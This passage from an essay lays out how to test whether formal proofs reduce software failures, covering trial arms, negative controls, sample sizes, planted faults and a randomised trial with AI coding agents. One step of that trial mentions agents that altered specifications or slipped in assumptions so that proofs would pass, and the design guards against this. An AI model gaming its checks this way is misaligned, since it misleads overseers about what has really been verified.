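In this example, a case study that compared only the ordinary and proof arms would credit proof with preventing 23 of 40 failures, although the proof itself accounts for four of the 23. A company deciding how to use its extra 50 hours should compare the proof arm with the extra-effort arm, which differ by 13 failures.

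The specification arm and the proof arm could have the same number of failures even if every proof is sound, because 30 more hours of testing might find the same faults as the proofs. That result would mean the proofs were no better than the tests they replaced, at least for this kind of program.

Teams in these two arms should write their specifications before they learn whether they will have to prove anything. Otherwise, a team that expects to write a proof may choose a specification that is easy to prove. If a failed proof later exposes a mistake in the specification, the correction counts as an effect of the proof.

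Some programs in the proof arm will probably never pass the gate. Even the best agent in the Vero study by Ye and colleagues left more than a third of the projects unfinished. If analysts dropped the unfinished programs, they would compare the easier programs in the proof arm with all the programs in the other arms. They should instead treat each unfinished program as the company would in practice. If the company would release the program without a finished proof, the program's failures count against the proof arm. If the company would cancel it, the analysts should report the cancellation as a drawback of requiring proof.

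The company must also prevent one arm's methods from reaching another. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes experiments in which an AI reviewer looked for one planted bug in each of five Python functions. The reviewer was supposed to work without a specification, but in one experiment the functions' docstrings, the short descriptions that programmers write at the top, stated the convention that the code should have followed. The reviewer could compare the code with the docstring, so the experiment accidentally tested whether specifications help. Detection rates in later experiments ranged from 0% to 100%, depending partly on how much specialised knowledge was needed to find a bug. In the four-arm trial, every team should start from the same requirements in plain English, and the ordinary and extra-effort teams should never see the formal specifications.

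Recruiting the teams may be the hardest part. ter Beek and Ferrari (2022), in *Empirical Formal Methods*, point out that experts usually know only particular tools, so finding enough people with similar expertise is difficult. One team can't build the same program by two methods either, because it will have learned about the task the first time. They recommend testing one step of a method at a time. A company that could run only two arms might therefore choose the specification and proof arms, since comparing them isolates the effect of proof.

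### What each explanation predicts

The total number of failures in each arm is less informative than the kinds of failure. Covered failures are those that the theorem would exclude, such as an overflow in the refund function. Negative-control failures are those that neither the proof nor the specification could affect, such as a wrong name in the email that confirms a refund. If one explanation were entirely responsible, the results might look like this:

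| Main cause of the improvement | Kind of failure | Ordinary | Extra effort | Specification | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof | Covered | 40 | 36 | 34 | 2 |
| | Negative control | 40 | 36 | 36 | 36 |
| Formal specification | Covered | 40 | 36 | 12 | 11 |
| | Negative control | 40 | 36 | 36 | 36 |
| Discipline | Covered | 40 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| | Negative control | 40 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

If proof works, covered failures fall sharply only in the proof arm, and negative-control failures barely change. If discipline is responsible, both kinds of failure fall together, and the specification arm does as well as the proof arm. Real results would probably show some of both effects. For example, covered failures might fall by 90% and negative-control failures by 30%, which would suggest that discipline explains some of the improvement but not most of it.

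The case for proof would be stronger if the effect grew with the share of the code that has been proved. To test this, the organisers could choose at random whether a quarter, half or three-quarters of each program's modules get a proof, and which ones. Because the same team writes the whole program, a difference between its proved and unproved modules can't be due to the team's skill. Csmith's results for CompCert allow a similar comparison, but CompCert's developers chose which parts to prove first.

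The number of theorems proved is a poor measure of that share, because easy theorems can inflate it. A better measure is the share of failures in the ordinary arm that came from the modules that have proofs in the proof arm. If those modules hold half the code but caused only 5% of the failures, we should expect the proofs to prevent few failures.

The other observation is that failed proofs expose faults that strong testing misses. Before the proofs begin, the organisers could give a copy of each program to an independent team, which would test it for as long as the provers work on it. The organisers would then compare the two lists of faults and estimate how often each fault would cause a failure in real use. These testers would only look for faults, unlike the test writers on SHOLIS, who had other work as well.

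### Choosing a negative control

Epidemiologists use negative controls when they can't be sure that two groups of patients are comparable. One reason for doubt is detection bias, in which people look harder for an illness in one group than in the other. *Detection bias and the role of negative control outcomes* (Núñez and Matthews, 2025) discusses a study which found that people who started taking statins, a type of heart drug, were more likely to be diagnosed with diabetes. Statins might cause diabetes, or patients on statins might see doctors more often and get more tests.

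That study used stomach ulcers as a negative control, which Núñez and Matthews consider only partly suitable. An ulcer usually causes pain that sends the patient to a doctor, whereas routine screening often finds diabetes in people without symptoms. If statin patients had more routine tests, diagnoses of diabetes would rise but diagnoses of ulcers might not. A negative control therefore has to be detected in the same way as the main outcome.

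In the refund system, a customer might report a wrong name in an email, but only an audit would reveal an oversized refund. If auditors examined the verified programs less often, the company would record fewer oversized refunds and the same number of complaints about names, just as it would if the proof had worked. The company could prevent this with one automatic nightly check that compares each refund and its confirmation email with the original request.

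The right control also depends on which arms we compare. Approvals based on a stale permission table are a reasonable control when comparing the specification arm with the proof arm, provided that the specification ignores the table's age and the proof doesn't prompt anyone to include it. They are a bad control when comparing the extra-effort arm with the specification arm, because someone who writes a formal rule may well ask how old the table is.

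Another option is to count the main outcome during a period when the treatment can't have worked yet. Núñez and Matthews mention studies that compared infection rates in the two weeks after a covid-19 vaccination, before antibodies had formed. A company could count overflows between the day it announces the proof gate and the day the first proved version goes live. If overflows already fall during that period, something other than the proof is responsible, such as the announcement.

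*Negative controls and how to use them* advises researchers to state the suspected bias and its expected direction before they look at the data. Otherwise, they could try several controls and report only the one that suits them. *Negative controls*, a paper on the method's limits, warns that two biases can cancel out even when the control is well chosen. For example, a more careful team might make half as many mistakes with names while a stricter audit catches twice the share of them, leaving the recorded count the same. An unchanged control therefore makes confounding less likely but doesn't rule it out.

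### How many failures and how many projects

Suppose two arms run for the same number of hours, and we count a failures in one and b in the other. If failures occur independently at a steady rate, the logarithm of the ratio a/b has a standard error of about √(1/a + 1/b). We want an 80% chance of detecting a halving at the 5% significance level. For this, the logarithm of 2, or 0.693, must be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 times the standard error:

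    b = a/2, so the standard error is √(1/a + 2/a) = √(3/a)
    0.693 = 2.80 × √(3/a)
    a = 3 × (2.80 / 0.693)² ≈ 49,   b ≈ 25

So we need about 49 failures in the control arm and 25 in the other. How long this takes depends on how often the software fails.

| Failure rate in the control arm | Running time needed in each arm | With one copy running | With 10,000 copies running |
|---|---|---|---|
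| One per 1,000 hours | 49,000 hours | 5.6 years | 5 hours |
| One per 10 million hours | 490 million hours | 56,000 years | 5.6 years |

We need more failures in the control arm when the proof covers only some failures and we count all of them. For the company with 40 failures a year, the proof removed 95% of the covered failures but only 28.5% of the total, and we would need about 167 failures in the control arm to detect the smaller drop. If we count only the covered failures, about ten are enough, because a 95% drop is easy to detect. Since 30% of the company's failures were covered, the control arm would reach ten covered failures after about 33 failures in all. Counting only the covered failures therefore cuts the required running time by about 80%, but only if people can reliably tell which failures are covered.

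#### Why projects are the unit

The calculation treats every failure as separate evidence, which is wrong for software. If the refund function has one overflow bug and an attacker uses it 49 times, the 49 failures are evidence of only one mistake by one team. Running 10,000 copies makes such a bug appear sooner but doesn't show how often other teams would make the same mistake. The trial assigns methods to projects, so we have to count projects.

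How many we need depends on how unequal their failure rates are. Let k be the standard deviation of the failure rate across projects that use the same method, divided by the average rate. Even if every program runs long enough for us to measure its own failure rate exactly, the same reasoning as before gives:

    projects in each arm ≈ 2 × k² × (2.80 / 0.693)² ≈ 33 × k²

| k | Projects needed in each arm |
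|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9 |
| 1 | 33 |
| 3.8 | Nearly 500 |

Gleirscher and colleagues cite a recommendation to compare ten similar projects that use formal methods with ten that don't. By this formula, ten projects per arm would be enough to detect a halving only if k is about 0.55 or less.

The value of k could be much higher. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI agents. They ran 48 agent-written versions of the same program on a million random inputs, and the versions failed an average of 387 times each. If all the versions had been equally unreliable, two or more would have failed by chance on about 167 of the inputs. Using the versions' actual failure rates, Ron and colleagues calculated that this would happen on only 115. The lower figure implies that a few bad versions caused most of the failures,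 and it gives a k of about 3.8. The versions came from many different AI models, so a trial that used only one model would probably have a lower k.

Building the same program in every arm also helps, because differences between tasks then cancel out. A company usually can't afford to have human teams build everything four times, but a pilot study with a few programs could at least estimate k before anyone pays for the full trial.

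### Measuring failures fairly

The main outcome should be the loss from failures in use. A trial will rarely last long enough to measure rare and expensive failures well, so the organisers should also report covered and negative-control failures separately. Before the trial starts, they should decide how to classify failures. Gleirscher and colleagues report that in a sample of 377 incident reports from aviation, railways and other sectors, the root causes were rarely documented in enough detail to be useful. Analysts relying on reports like these would often be unable to tell which failures a proof would have covered.

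The choice of software will strongly affect the result. The National Research Council cites a study of fatal accidents in which coding bugs caused only 3% of the failures due to developers' mistakes. Mistakes about requirements are by far the largest class of problems, followed by poor design of the parts people use. In security, however, the overwhelming majority of reported vulnerabilities are in the code. A trial with security software would therefore have the best chance of finding an effect, but a large effect there would be weak evidence of an effect on fatal accidents.

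People who look for failures should not know which arm a program belongs to. Núñez and Matthews describe a trial of surgical masks in which participants reported their own symptoms. People who felt protected by a mask may have been less likely to blame a cough on an infection. Similarly, a manager who knows that the refund function is verified may blame a wrong refund on the permission table. Prover annotations make verified source code easy to recognise, so testers should receive only the compiled program. Automatic logging would help too, because it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the software.

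#### Planting faults to check the search

Organisers can check whether the testers searched equally hard in each arm by planting some faults of their own just before the final tests.

| | Proof arm | Extra-effort arm |
|---|---|---|
| Planted faults found | 60% | 90% |
| Other faults found | 12 | 18 |
| Estimated number of other faults present | 12 / 0.6 = 20 | 18 / 0.9 = 20 |

In this invented example, testers found a third fewer faults in the proof arm only because they missed more of them. The correction for missed faults assumes that planted faults are as hard to find as natural ones.

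Planting faults is now cheap. In *WitnessGym*, Qi, Xu and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent to create 1,300 cases with planted bugs in six real Java projects, for about $13 each. Two AI models had difficulty distinguishing the planted bugs from historical ones. But Qi and colleagues kept a bug only if one of the project's existing tests could be made to expose it, so their method would tend to leave out faults that depend on unlucky timing or very unusual inputs, where proof should have its greatest advantage. A trial that planted only bugs that existing tests could be made to expose could overestimate how many of the remaining faults its testers had found.

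Planted faults can also test the arms themselves. For example, the badge reader's customer deliberately put two mistakes into the requirements. Such mistakes are more informative than planted coding errors, because a proof that code meets its requirements can succeed even when the requirements are wrong.

### Natural experiments

Few companies will pay for a four-arm trial. But sometimes a rule or a timetable determines who uses a method, and researchers can compare the resulting groups.

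#### Introducing the gate team by team

A large company could introduce a proof gate gradually, with ten randomly chosen teams starting each quarter. Teams still waiting serve as the comparison. Suppose the first ten teams go from 20 failures a quarter to 8, while the waiting teams go from 20 to 15 over the same period. Something other than the gate, perhaps a better testing tool, probably accounts for five of the 12 failures the first teams avoided, and the gate for the other seven.

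Without the waiting teams, the gate would get credit for all 12. Large improvements can happen without a proof gate. The National Research Council reports that Windows Server 2003 had about half as many critical security vulnerabilities in use as Windows 2000, after Microsoft added measures such as threat modelling and static analysis. If Microsoft had also introduced a proof gate between the two versions, someone comparing them might have credited the gate with the whole improvement.

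The random order matters because managers would otherwise probably start with the keenest teams. To separate the effect of specification from that of proof, the company could require each team to write formal specifications first and to prove its code a few quarters later. If most of the fall in failures came before the proofs, the proofs did not cause most of the fall.

Researchers would also have to check that the gate didn't change how often people report failures. According to the Council, a survey of more than 1,000 medical device failures found that only 1% had been reported to the US regulator. If better record-keeping raised that share to 2%, the number of reported failures would double even though the devices were no worse.

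#### Thresholds in safety standards

Safety standards classify software by the harm it could do and add requirements at the higher levels. Programs just above and just below a threshold may be similar, so a sharp difference in their failures could show the effect of the added requirements.

The aviation standard DO-178B provides an example of discipline without proof. Level A is for software whose failure could be catastrophic, and Level B is for the next most serious category. The main difference is that Level A requires stricter test coverage, which must show that each condition in the code can change the outcome of a decision. The National Research Council cites a study that found no discernible difference between the levels in the anomalies that remained, many of which were serious. It concludes that the stricter coverage does not significantly improve the chance of finding serious defects.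 However, Level A programs may be harder to write, which could hide a real benefit.

Nobody can make the same comparison for proof yet, because too few products have crossed a threshold that requires it. The Common Criteria came closest to setting one, by requiring formal specification from level five. But when the Council reported in 2007, only seven of more than 400 certified products other than smart cards had reached that level. Gleirscher and colleagues found that the main standards for industrial, automotive and aviation software only "highly recommend" formal methods, even at their highest levels.

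A regulator could create a natural experiment by requiring proof above some threshold and changing nothing else there. But companies near the threshold would have a reason to argue for the lower category. If weaker teams did this more often, the programs above the threshold would have fewer failures even if the proofs achieved nothing. The regulator would therefore need to set each program's category itself or base it on something companies can't easily change, such as the number of people who could be harmed.

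### A randomised trial with AI agents

AI agents remove several obstacles to the four-arm trial. Every arm can use copies of the same agent, so no arm has more skilled developers. The agent can start each task without any memory of the others, so it doesn't learn from one arm and apply the lesson in the next. It can also build the same program many times. A trial might work like this:

1. The organisers collect 150 new tasks with requirements in plain English. People write and review a formal specification for each.
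2. The same AI model attempts each task three times in each arm, which makes 1,800 runs.
3. All four arms use a programming language that supports proof, whether or not they prove anything, and have the same spending limit apart from the cheaper ordinary arm.
4. A separate program checks every proof against a fresh copy of the specification, so that an agent can't change the specification or slip in an assumption, as Philipp found his agents doing.
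5. The organisers run all the programs on the same realistic requests, let the same attackers try to break them, and count the failures by kind.

The trial's agents would cost about $180,000 if each run costs about $100, roughly what the best agent in the Vero study cost per completed project. Preparing the specifications at two days each would take 300 working days, which could easily cost as much. Every arm would get the same final checks, which would avoid the main weakness of SWE-Proof.

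The choice of language in step 3 matters because a language designed for proof usually rules out some mistakes even if nobody writes a proof. If the ordinary arm used Python and the proof arm used SPARK, nobody could tell whether the language or the proofs had made the difference.

#### Agents make the same mistakes

Copies of an agent are not independent developers. Ron and colleagues used 23 AI models, five coding tools and three programming languages, yet two or more of their programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with 115 expected by chance. They traced many of the shared failures to ambiguous or especially difficult parts of the specification. If all 1,800 runs used a single specification, one ambiguous sentence could decide the result. The number of tasks therefore matters more than the number of runs, and the analysts should first average the three attempts at each task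 in each arm.

The tasks should also be new. Knight and Leveson's program dates from the 1980s, and the models' training data may include discussions of it, or even solutions. An agent that can reproduce a correct solution from its training data would do well in every arm, making the methods look more similar than they are.

#### What should the extra-effort arm do?

Giving both arms of a comparison the same number of tokens, the units of text that models process, is fair only if each arm uses them well. Kwon (2026), in *A Governance Methodology Layer for AI-Assisted Software Development*, compared a structured AI review with an unstructured one that used a matched number of tokens. Under lenient scoring, the structured review found five of the eight known problems (62%) and the unstructured review found four (50%). Matching the token counts was a good idea, but the study is too small to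 show which review was better.

For agents, one of the best uses of extra money may be to write the program three times and let the versions vote. Ron and colleagues tried all 17,296 possible groups of three from their 48 programs. The average number of failures per million inputs fell from 387 to 131, and 68% of the groups had no failures. Much of this improvement probably came from outvoting a few very bad versions. Even so, a company could cut failures by about two-thirds without writing any theorems, which is a high standard for proof to meet. If the extra-effort arm only asked the agent to check its work again, the trial could overestimate the advantage of proof.

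Voting should do worst on hard tasks where agents repeat the same coding error, while proof should do well on those tasks if the specification is right. The organisers could test this by planting mistakes in the requirements of some tasks and choosing others that are simply difficult to program.

#### How far the result would apply

The trial would measure failures under simulated use, with attackers who have limited time. Its results would also become outdated as models improve. An agent that makes fewer coding errors leaves fewer for a proof to remove, while a better prover can cover more of the program, so the effect of proof could grow or shrink. The organisers could repeat the trial with each major new model at little extra cost, since the specifications would already exist. They would have to keep the tasks private so that the next model couldn't train on them.

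The most serious limitation of a trial with agents is that it cannot measure any effect a proof gate has on discipline in a company. A gate may change whom managers hire, how much time they allow and whether anyone dares to delay a release, but copies of an agent working for a few hours have no such managers. The trial could show how much proof adds to agent-written code, but measuring the gate's effect on the people around that code would require a staggered introduction in real companies.
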